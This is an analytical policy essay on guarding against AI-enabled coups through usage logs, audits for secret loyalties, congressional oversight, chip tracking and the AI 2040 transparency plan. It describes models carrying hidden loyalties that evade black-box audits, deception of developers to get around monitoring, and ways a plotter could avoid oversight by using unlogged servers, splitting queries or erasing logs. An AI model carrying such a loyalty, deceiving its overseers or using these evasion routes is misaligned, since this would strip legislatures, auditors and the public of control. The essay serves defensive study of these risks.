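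This kind of review works best against people who need AI's help with many improper tasks. Suppose a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing each improper request, independently of the others. Someone who makes one request will probably escape notice, but someone who makes 60 has about a 95% chance of being caught (1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95). A plotter who replaced a whole staff with AI would probably have to make far more than 60 requests. But review comes too late if a single order to armed robots is enough for a catastrophe, so Davidson and colleagues would keep AI systems out of the military until the systems resist misuse far better than they did in 2025.

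Davidson told AXRP that he would look especially at large uses of computing power inside companies and government. A coup might use systems that the organisation's leaders have formally approved, whereas people who worry about AI escaping human control look for systems that run without permission. Reviewers could start with the heaviest users, though a leader who only wanted strategic advice might use very little computing power.

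### Who should see the records

Logs of AI use will not restrain a chief executive if only the chief executive's staff can read them. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing information about who uses AI, and for what, with many of the company's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties and independent experts. The public would get a version without the dangerous details. Developers could also configure AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. The information should go to many recipients because any one of them might be involved in the plot, as the head of South Korea's military counterintelligence was in 2024.

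They would also divide up decision-making, so that outsiders who saw a problem could act on it. A company would have a strong independent board, and its contracts with the government would let each side veto especially dangerous projects. Several people would have to approve any use of a model without its usual safeguards.

A powerful leader could try to remove these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues respond that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing information or a vote. They also think many would-be rulers are opportunists who would never start planning to seize power unless the means were already within reach. The argument about suppliers is the weakest of the three, because a government can threaten a company or switch to another, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The argument about opportunists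 is stronger, because even a safeguard that a determined leader could remove would deter someone who had not yet decided to seize power.

Companies have a reason to keep few records, because a court could order them to hand over logs as evidence. If the law required them to keep logs, careless companies would at least face the same risk as careful ones.

### Checking models for secret loyalties

Logs of a model's use may never reveal a secret loyalty, because the model can behave normally until a crisis. An auditor has to examine the model itself and how its developer made it. Davidson and colleagues would give auditors access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. They cite an experiment in which a team that could only question a model failed to find its hidden objective, while every team with the training data found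 it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) similarly found that questioning models from outside mostly failed to expose a planted loyalty, and that checking the training data worked better.

This means that an auditor who merely converses with a finished model gives little protection. But training data is useful only if the company hands over what it really used. Davidson and colleagues suggest several precautions:

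- Separate human teams control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work.
- More than one person reviews all the code.
- The company computes a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and stores it in several safe places. A later change to the weights would change the fingerprint, although a loyalty inserted during training would already be part of it.
- A team of testers tries to plant a loyalty under realistic conditions, to see whether anyone notices.

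Companies also worry that auditors will leak valuable methods. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) proposes AI auditors that keep no memory of an inspection unless they find wrongdoing. This would protect trade secrets, but an auditor that forgets every clean inspection cannot notice a pattern that builds up over months. One remedy would be to keep sealed records that only a court could open.

An AI auditor might itself have a secret loyalty. Fisher would therefore begin the audits while people still build AI and can object to what they see. Each trusted generation of systems would then help check the next, alongside the cross-checks between developers that Davidson also favours. This addresses the Prometheus story, in which each generation passes a hidden loyalty to its successor. The audits would have to start before such a loyalty is in place, because systems that already had it would approve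 successors that shared it.

### Proposals for government

A company's auditors cannot follow its model into a defence ministry. Forethought makes four proposals for the United States:

- Agencies would log all their use of AI, and the logs would count as federal records, which officials may not destroy as they please.
- Software would automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to an outside body, such as a congressional committee or a court like the one that secretly reviews requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance.
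- Staff in national security agencies would have a protected right to take concerns to Congress.
- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies on behalf of Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security.

These proposals compensate for one another's weaknesses. A whistleblower can report a conversation that isn't in any log, and a GAO auditor can check whether the logging works. Forethought said in 2026 that this kind of democratic oversight did not exist and was not on track to.

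Fisher would go much further, giving Congress as much computing power as the executive and AI inspectors that read every input, output and line of reasoning of the executive's AI systems as they work. If the inspectors found unconstitutional conduct, Congress could quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing. Fisher argues that speed is essential because AI could do as much damage to democracy in a month as people could in years.

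US agencies already have inspectors general, who report wrongdoing to Congress under a 1978 law. Fisher objects that they belong to the executive they inspect. President Trump dismissed about seventeen of them at once in January 2025, which supports the objection. Inspectors controlled by Congress would be harder to dismiss, but Fisher's version would also give Congress a live view of every military operation that uses AI, and any leak would be very serious. Congress's strongest power would be to cut off computing power, but it might hesitate to do so when it mattered most, because this could disable air defences during a war. Forethought's more selective alerts seem a better place to start.

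### One request, from log to response

Suppose a senior defence official asks his department's AI system which National Guard commanders would obey an order to close the roads around Congress. He might be preparing for a large protest or for a coup. If Congress had adopted Forethought's proposals and some of Fisher's, the request might go through five stages.

1. **Log entry.** The system records the question, the answer and the official's position, and sends a copy outside the department. A leader could avoid this by using a copy of the model on a separate server that keeps no log.
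2. **Flag.** Monitoring software from another developer compares the question with the official's earlier requests and raises an alert. A leader could divide the question among several assistants, or appoint the person who decides how sensitive the software should be.
3. **Delivery.** The alert goes straight to a congressional committee whose staff have security clearance. If it went through the department first, the leader's appointees could delay it or restrict who may read it.
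4. **Review.** A member of the committee's staff reads the surrounding requests and asks the department for an explanation. The department replies that it was planning for a protest. A chairman from the president's party might accept this too readily, so opposition members need to receive the alert as well.
5. **Response.** The committee can call witnesses, go to court, publicise the request or try to cut funding. A leader could ignore all of these if he already commanded an army of obedient machines.

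A leader would do best to prevent the log entry, because the later stages of monitoring depend on it. Auditors could look for missing entries by comparing the logs with the computing power that the department's machines used. This would reveal a large hidden project but probably not a single question. The leader would also need someone to set up an unlogged server, and that person might tell others.

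False alarms would be manageable if the software was accurate. Suppose a government made ten million AI requests a day and the software wrongly flagged one in 100,000. That would produce 100 false alarms a day, and if each took two hours to review, 25 people working eight-hour days could check them all. If the software wrongly flagged one request in 1,000, the government would need 2,500 reviewers, and they could easily miss a real plot among 10,000 false alarms a day.

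### Are AI workers easier to audit than people?

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle "much more auditable than humans". They often write out their reasoning as they work, and they automatically leave records that other AI systems can search for suspicious behaviour. Human officials leave far fewer records, and a private dinner like the South Korean president's produces no transcript that a committee could review.

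The argument is strongest for a leader's instructions, which a complete log would contain. It is weaker for the leader's intentions, because the leader could still plan without the AI system and give it only innocent-looking tasks.

Deleting records is also easier than silencing witnesses. After a failed coup, hundreds of soldiers who took part can testify about what they remember. If one administrator can erase the only copy of a log, an automated department may be harder to investigate than one staffed by people. The advantage that Forethought describes therefore depends on keeping copies where the leader can't access them.

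At present, companies that supply AI to governments often can't keep such copies. Forethought reports that government contracts often require zero data retention, which means the supplier keeps no record of requests and answers after processing them. Governments have a good reason to ask for this, because a supplier's archive of military requests would be a valuable target for foreign spies. But zero data retention also prevents the company from looking for patterns across months of use. The agency can still keep its own log, but the people whose conduct it records would control it.

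Fisher tells a fictional story about where this could lead. A general complains that the military's AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical, and the government pressures the company that supplies it. The few people with sufficient access retrain the model without its ethical safeguards. The government runs it in sealed-off data centres, so the company can't see what it does next, and most of the company's staff never learn that anything changed. Every step in the story relies on a customer complaint, restricted access or a confidential contract, all of which are ordinary practices.

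Much military and intelligence work is classified, which makes outside review even harder. Forethought accepts that campaign groups may achieve the least in these areas, although the danger there may be greatest. Committees and auditors with security clearance could still read the logs, particularly if cryptography limited what each could open.

The written reasoning may also become less useful as evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Reviewers should therefore rely mainly on the instructions people gave and the actions the systems took, and treat the reasoning as supporting evidence.

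### What the law requires of developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

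New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the final version allows 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make further rules, and adopts some of California's key definitions.

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that, unlike the other two state laws, SB 315 requires an independent audit every year. Whistleblower protections begin in 2027, and the audits and published safety plans start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

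Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees uncensored versions of the company's published documents, assesses its internal controls and reports whether it has complied with the law. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, whereas in the successful Brazilian audits the auditors were government employees and the targets were chosen by lottery.

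The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself, with access to source code if necessary. An evaluation with that much access might reveal a secret loyalty. The Act does not require companies to keep a continuous record of what their executives ask unreleased models to do, and it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

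### Do these laws cover a company's own leaders?

The state laws cover internal use, but they define the danger too narrowly to catch most plots. In AGORA's text of the California law, a catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
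- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

If a chief executive personally directs a model to plan a takeover, the second and third conditions don't apply, because the model is under close human supervision and does exactly what its user wants. Whichever conditions apply, the definition excludes the risk if nobody dies and no property is damaged. The Illinois General Assembly's text has the same definition.

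The California law comes closer to covering a secret loyalty. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. If a chief executive had a model trained to deceive the company's own safety team, a prosecutor could argue that the model had deceived its developer. But the deception must also increase the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines narrowly.

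The whistleblower rules address misconduct by company leaders. Large developers must let certain staff report dangers anonymously, and they normally show these reports to officers and directors every quarter, but they don't have to show a report to anyone accused in it. But the special protections cover only staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed odd training data might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which may not help if planting a loyalty in a model is legal.

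Companies' published safety plans are the best place for commitments to log executives' use of AI and test models for secret loyalties. The plans must already explain how a company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by insiders. California can penalise a company up to $1 million for each violation of its plan, and in Illinois an auditor would check compliance from 2028. But companies don't have to make these commitments, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

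Government use is harder to cover. Both texts exclude lawful activity of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Even if the state amended the law to require logs, a federal contract that demanded zero data retention would override that requirement.

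## Monitoring chips and data centres

An official who keeps no log of an AI system's use still needs chips to run it. Some researchers and legislators therefore want to monitor advanced chips, to learn who owns them, where they are and how much computing they do.

### Why chips are easier to watch than people

Only a few companies can make advanced chips, whereas ideas and trained models are easy to copy and share. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a supply chain in which NVIDIA dominates chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing, and a handful of firms such as ASML make the factories' equipment. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end AI chip, so inspectors could ignore the chips in phones, cars and home computers.

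Developers of the most advanced AI also need these chips in large numbers, typically more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 model by 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, about as much as 60,000 average American homes. A site of this size needs a large power supply and cooling equipment, which are difficult to hide from satellites or the electricity company.

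Even so, the US government has lost track of a great many chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Such estimates are very uncertain. One for 2024 alone, in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), ranged from tens of thousands to a million. The small number of manufacturers makes it fairly easy to find out how many chips exist, but it is much harder to find out where they went, because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these stages.

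### What the hardware can reveal

An inspector could first check ownership by comparing the chipmaker's sales records with the serial numbers in a data centre. To check a chip's location remotely, a trusted server can send it a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the signal has to go there and back. Replies to several servers narrow the area further, and AI Frontiers reports that fewer than 500 servers could cover the world with good accuracy.

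Delaying the reply can only make the chip look further away. A long enough delay would make almost anywhere on Earth a possible location, which would itself look suspicious. A smuggler could do better by extracting the key and using another device to reply from a permitted country, but this would take highly specialised tools. Even an honest reply locates a chip only to within about 20 miles at best, according to the CSET figure given in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart.

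The size of a training run depends on the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second and might achieve 40% of that in practice. A cluster of 100,000 would take about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, while a cluster of 1,000 would take eight years. An inspector who knows the size of a cluster can therefore estimate the largest model its owner could have trained, and a power meter can show whether the chips were busy.

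Network traffic can indicate what type of work chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, whereas copies of a finished model can run almost independently. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between chips, which could help verify which ones are working together. However, developers now do much of their training by running many copies of a model on practice tasks, so the two traffic patterns overlap more than they used to.

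The most demanding task is to check whether owners use their chips as they have declared. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide it into four parts. Inspectors would have to establish that:

1. the owner's models and their outputs were produced in the way the owner claims;
2. the models, data and code have the properties that the rules require, such as a passing score on a safety test;
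3. the declared work accounts for all the computing at known data centres;
4. nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips.

The third part resembles bookkeeping. If 100,000 chips ran for 30 days, the owner would have to account for three million chip-days. If the declared projects added up to only two million, inspectors would ask how the other million were used.

### Six ways to check an agreement

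Baker and colleagues consider rival states that agree to limit or test their most powerful AI but don't trust each other to comply. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they set out six approaches to checking compliance. These cover only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Approach | What it could detect | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Programs, models or data that differ from the declared ones | Some features are already common, but using them for verification needs more research | States must trust the chips' suppliers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
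| Network taps, which intercept data passing between chips | Work that doesn't match the owner's declaration | Engineers could add some versions to existing chips; the strongest need redesigned equipment | The taps must be secure and acceptable to both sides, and nobody has perfected the analysis |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Computing that the owner hasn't declared | Engineers could add them to existing data centres, but the analysis has unsolved problems | Inspectors also need a trusted computer cluster to check the declared work |
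| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that a member of staff knows about | Nearly ready | They fail if few people know, or if those people are loyal |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts of what happened | Nearly ready, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Hidden sites and other violations, through spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

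Sensors alone can show that chips are busy but not what they are doing. Inspectors could therefore rerun part of the declared work. The developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and hands them over with the training data. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one copy to the next on a cluster both sides trust, and check that they get the same result. If the developer lied about 10 intervals in 100, checking 20 would give roughly a 90% chance of finding at least one lie. If the developer lied about only one, the chance would be 20%. Baker and colleagues also say that recognising data and code designed to fool such tests is an open problem.

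They describe the six approaches as largely independent, and think a full version of each could verify compliance by itself. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, and these chances were independent, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. But the last three approaches depend heavily on people who might talk, and there would be few such people if AIs did most of the work. Without those three, the chance of missing the violation would rise to 12.5%.

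The three technical approaches are also the least ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade them until researchers make substantial progress, while whistleblowing needs no new technology. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Such rewards would work best during the next few years, while AI projects still employ many people.

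### American law and NVIDIA's own checks in late 2026

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking that exported chips have not gone to a forbidden country. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, 2026, the last legislator who had to approve the bill agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

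The department would choose among several methods. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lists "periodic on-site audits" as one option and gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit. Random inspections, like those in Brazil's audit lottery, would answer this sensible objection.

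CSET's researchers compared five methods and judged that only physical inspections and the timing of replies from chips were good enough. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results.

The chip industry's main American association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said NVIDIA representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

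In December 2025, NVIDIA described new software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that customers could choose to install to monitor their chips. It said that the chips themselves contained no tracking technology or kill switches. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that by early November 2026, the company required cloud providers in the region to use the software if they wanted official partner status. On November 30, NVIDIA announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it.

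The software covers more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the estimated number smuggled into China in two years. NVIDIA gave no date for the new requirement and, according to Voltgrid News, did not explain what would happen to companies that refuse. Attestation, a cryptographic check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration, works only on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

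A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control office tried to close this gap by announcing a rule against evading the export restrictions by renting chips in third countries (BIS, 2026).

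Under the rule, exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers.

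### What would this reveal about a seizure of power?

The American measures are designed to keep chips and computing power from China. They would not have exposed Nathan Reeves, who ran a government project on American soil in the Prometheus story. To guard against people like him, a country would also have to monitor chips at home and make sure the results reach people outside the executive. The AI 2040 plan has broader coverage of this kind, with a chip inventory and site inspections.

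Monitoring chips and data centres would be good at exposing a large secret project. If a president or an AI company built an undeclared data centre, a legislature could learn of it while the builders were still installing equipment. A register of chips by owner would also show whether one company was acquiring far more chips than its rivals, so regulators could respond before it had systems that nobody else could test.

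Monitoring could also help between countries. Governments that can't see a rival's build-up may assume the worst and race to stay ahead, which gives them a reason to merge all their AI development into one secret programme. Davidson and colleagues consider a single leading project especially dangerous. If both sides could verify a limit on large training runs, each would have a weaker excuse for such a programme.

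The hardware could also make audits for secret loyalties more reliable. Inspectors could rerun random parts of a model's training to check whether the company had handed over the real training data or a cleaned-up version. But a small random sample would probably miss a loyalty added in a short final stage, so inspectors would need to rerun the last stages every time.

Compute monitoring is much weaker against the owner of a lawful data centre. Suppose an executive wants a thousand AI strategists to plan a takeover, and each chip can run ten of them. The strategists would need 100 chips, or 0.1% of a site with 100,000, which is too few to detect by metering the site's power. The company could truthfully declare that it uses those chips to run its own model for its own staff. Only a record of the executive's requests would reveal the plan, and keeping and checking that record requires the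 logs and reviewers that Davidson and colleagues propose.

Inspectors might likewise know exactly how many operations went into training the model that controls an army's drones, but they could not tell from this number whose orders the drones obey. The drones' own chips would also fall outside a system that counts only large clusters.

It also matters who receives the information. Under an international agreement, foreign inspectors might report a hidden data centre to their own governments, but they would have no obvious reason to tell a parliament that its president was misusing a declared one. Two autocrats could verify that they were both complying with the agreement while each used AI to tighten control at home.

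Some of the hardware could help a leader seize power. O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that stop working unless they have a valid licence. These would be a powerful way to enforce safety rules, but a president who controlled the licences could also switch off a rival's AI, or a court's. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A device that only reports what a chip is doing could not be used to switch it off.

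### Would the monitoring stay narrow?

Supporters of compute monitoring present it as a limited alternative to watching people. Ordinary users don't own thousands of AI chips, and a location check, which times a chip's replies, doesn't read what the chip is processing. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says this method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance. That is true of the timing method by itself, but network taps, another mechanism under discussion, intercept the data that passes between chips.

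Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) cites technology policy experts who think a location requirement could lead to more intrusive controls on chips. Other critics compare the requirement to the Clipper Chip, a device the US government proposed in the 1990s that would have let the authorities read encrypted communications. Supporters reply that iPhones already report their location and that owners can disable them remotely if they are stolen. But iPhone owners choose to use that feature, whereas a government would require the chip checks.

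Events in November 2026 partly support the critics. NVIDIA's software went from an optional service to a condition of business for some customers in less than a year. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the export-control office had advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its rules. The office has now extended controls from the sale of chips to their use, because companies could avoid the old controls by renting. Foreign data centres must also find out who owns their customers. But the new rule still has a threshold of hundreds of chips, and it exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

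Falling hardware requirements could create much stronger pressure to expand monitoring. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to develop today, and better methods reduce the number by two-thirds every year. After three years it would take about 3,700 chips, still within the range that Baker and colleagues consider. After five years it would take about 400, which a university might own, and after ten years it would take two. A government determined to prevent anyone from developing that ability would eventually have to monitor small businesses and private homes. Such monitoring would be close to Bostrom's Panopticon, though it would track computers instead of people's hands.

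The best reply is that power depends on having an advantage over others. By the time two chips are enough for today's most dangerous abilities, the largest companies and governments will have far more capable systems, and so will the institutions that defend against a coup. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over the past decade, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A would-be ruler will therefore probably still need an enormous cluster, so inspectors could keep watching only the largest sites and raise the size threshold for inspection as those sites grow.

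This reply works for seizures of power but not for engineered pandemics. A pathogen kills people whether or not someone else has a better AI system, so the danger grows as cheaper hardware gives more people the ability to make one. If compute monitoring grows into general surveillance, fear of mass destruction is therefore more likely to be the cause than fear of coups. The reply also assumes that armies, courts and legislatures keep their own systems up to date. If a parliament still relied on ten-year-old software, a plotter with a few hundred chips might have enough of an advantage to seize power.

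Lawmakers could reduce the risk of monitoring expanding to smaller owners by setting the threshold as a share of the largest known cluster, such as 5%, instead of a fixed number of chips. If the largest cluster had 100,000 chips, monitoring would begin at 5,000, and if it had a million, monitoring would begin at 50,000. A government that wanted to monitor smaller owners would then have to ask the legislature to change the law.

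## Opening frontier AI research to public view: the AI 2040 plan

Inspectors who count chips can't tell whose orders a finished AI system will follow. To find out, outsiders would have to see how its developer trained it. The most detailed proposal for letting them do so is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. It calls for the United States and China to monitor each other's AI chips, and for developers to publish nearly all their research on the most advanced systems.

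The AI Futures Project was already known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario with two endings, human extinction and permanent rule by a few people. Both result from a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *AI 2040* presents its scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its year-by-year story, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists three means: slower research, more transparency from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

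### Why Daniel Kokotajlo turned against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, had argued for openness a year earlier in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every mental task. He expected the first company that built it to keep it secret for months, for fear of a public backlash, faster competitors or a government shutdown. A few dozen people would then decide whether the system was safe. He predicted they would tell the president, because a president who already knew would treat any whistleblower as a traitor. If the system obeyed its makers, this group could use it to take over the government.

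Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy. He thought that openness would speed up the race, and that the best protection against bad people was for good people to build AGI first. He changed his mind because rivals seemed to be racing as hard as they could anyway, and foreign spies would probably learn the secrets, just as Stalin learned of the atomic bomb while the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress. He also came to think that power would tempt even good people, who might, for example, ask their AI how to avoid prosecution for reckless decisions they had made while developing it.

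The AI 2040 plan proposes that companies publish the test scores of their unreleased models and let at least ten thousand outside researchers study the models. Companies would also publish a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe, and let their staff criticise it in public without permission. The models' weights would stay secret to keep them from terrorists.

A commenter replied that public knowledge alone wouldn't shift power. Whoever chose the AI's goals would still hold power, and a president who learned of the project could take it over. AI 2040 partly addresses this objection by adding foreign monitors, limits on chips and many more developers.

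### The deal with China

Neither country wants to slow down alone, and neither trusts the other to keep a promise. Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the plan but is not one of its listed authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how they could reach a deal that needs no trust:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Inspectors at the few factories that make them check that every shipment goes to a licensed customer.
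2. They find the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. Owners move the chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", where auditors from the other country make sure that the monitoring equipment works.

Companies would still own and run the data centres, and each government would regulate its own companies. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the hardware at a few billion dollars. Either government could eventually halt the other's chips remotely, knowing the other would do the same in return.

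The 98.5% figure looks optimistic given how many chips smugglers have moved. They may have taken 450,000 into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of those stayed hidden, the world would need to have 30 million such chips for the hidden ones to make up only 1.5% of the total.

But smuggled chips are not always hidden. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records and trade and company data to identify routes by which restricted NVIDIA chips were probably reaching Chinese users, including universities. If the Chinese government had signed the deal, it would also have a reason to declare most of its smuggled chips, because it could then use them openly.

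The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This sets a rough deadline for the plan, and Alexander mentions two others: arms agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after about two years, and better technology will eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide. In the scenario, developers therefore move ahead quickly under supervision, pause in the mid-2030s when their systems match top human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

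### What the public would see

Total research transparency separates two kinds of data centre. Research data centres train models and run experiments. Inference data centres only run finished models from an approved list, for uses such as chatbots and robots.

Material in a research data centre goes into one of two internal databases. The opaque database holds the weights, some of the training data and a few other sensitive details, and nobody, including the company's own researchers, can read it directly. The transparent internal database holds the rest, such as the code, the instructions people give to AI systems and the systems' written reasoning. Outsiders can't open it directly, but anyone may request material from it. A third, public database records whatever enters or leaves the data centre.

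Members of the public could also buy computing time inside a research data centre and run experiments on partly trained models, as the company's researchers do. American and Chinese auditors would check that every company logged its work properly.

The plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte per second to protect the weights. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills a million megabytes, so sending it would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, even if a thief had the whole connection. Research methods could still get out quickly, since a million lines of code, at 40 characters a line, would take 40 seconds to send.

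How well this works depends on the thief's share of the connection. Users would bid for capacity in a continuous auction, and a thief who won 1% of it would need more than three years to send the terabyte. Alexander writes that stealing the weights over the network would take decades, but for a model of this size, that is true only if the thief gets less than about 0.16% of the capacity. A rich thief could bid for much more. The purchase would be conspicuous, though, and the public database would keep a copy of everything sent, which would help investigators but also anyone else who managed to decode it.

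The plan sorts the uses of AI into three risk tiers:

- **Extreme risk:** AI systems that do AI research. They run only inside research data centres, under special controls.
- **High risk:** systems that help to build robots or chips, or that do research relevant to engineered pandemics. They run in inference data centres, whose operators must keep logs.
- **Lower risk:** everything else, including most business and personal use. Operators may run these systems without keeping any records, but only if the models are behind the frontier.

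Guards would carry the high-risk logs, and some of the others, to the research data centres for safety researchers to study. But a request for help with a coup could easily fall into the lowest tier, since political strategy doesn't involve robots or viruses. If an older model was good enough for the task, there might be no record of the request. Total research transparency therefore doesn't replace logs of what executives and officials ask AI to do.

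### Four degrees of openness

The team compared total transparency with three alternatives and guessed how much of each year's progress in algorithms (the methods used to build AI) would leak to hidden projects.

| Option | What outsiders would learn | New models? | Share of algorithmic progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except the weights and some data | Yes | About 67% |
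| Filtered transparency | Auditors' reports, after both governments have removed sensitive parts | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Almost nothing, because researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside | Yes | About 14% |
| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No | None, because there is nothing new to leak |

Total transparency would not leak all progress, because some of it consists of improvements to large datasets that stay inside the data centres. Filtered transparency would leak nearly half, because researchers remember ideas when they leave work. On these figures, a hidden project would gain only about 1.4 times as much progress from total transparency as from filtered transparency. The team calls the estimates very rough and says it has no expertise in security. If filtered transparency actually leaked 20%, a hidden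 project would gain more than three times as much from total transparency.

Algorithmic security would leak the least of the three options that allow new models, but it is the worst for preventing concentration of power. A sealed site whose staff can't talk to outsiders is much like Nathan Reeves's project with a few auditors added. Filtered transparency is safer on this count, but officials would still depend on a small circle of experts, many of whom work for the companies being regulated. The team prefers full publication because it worries more about bad regulation than about hidden projects.

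### Would publication spread power?

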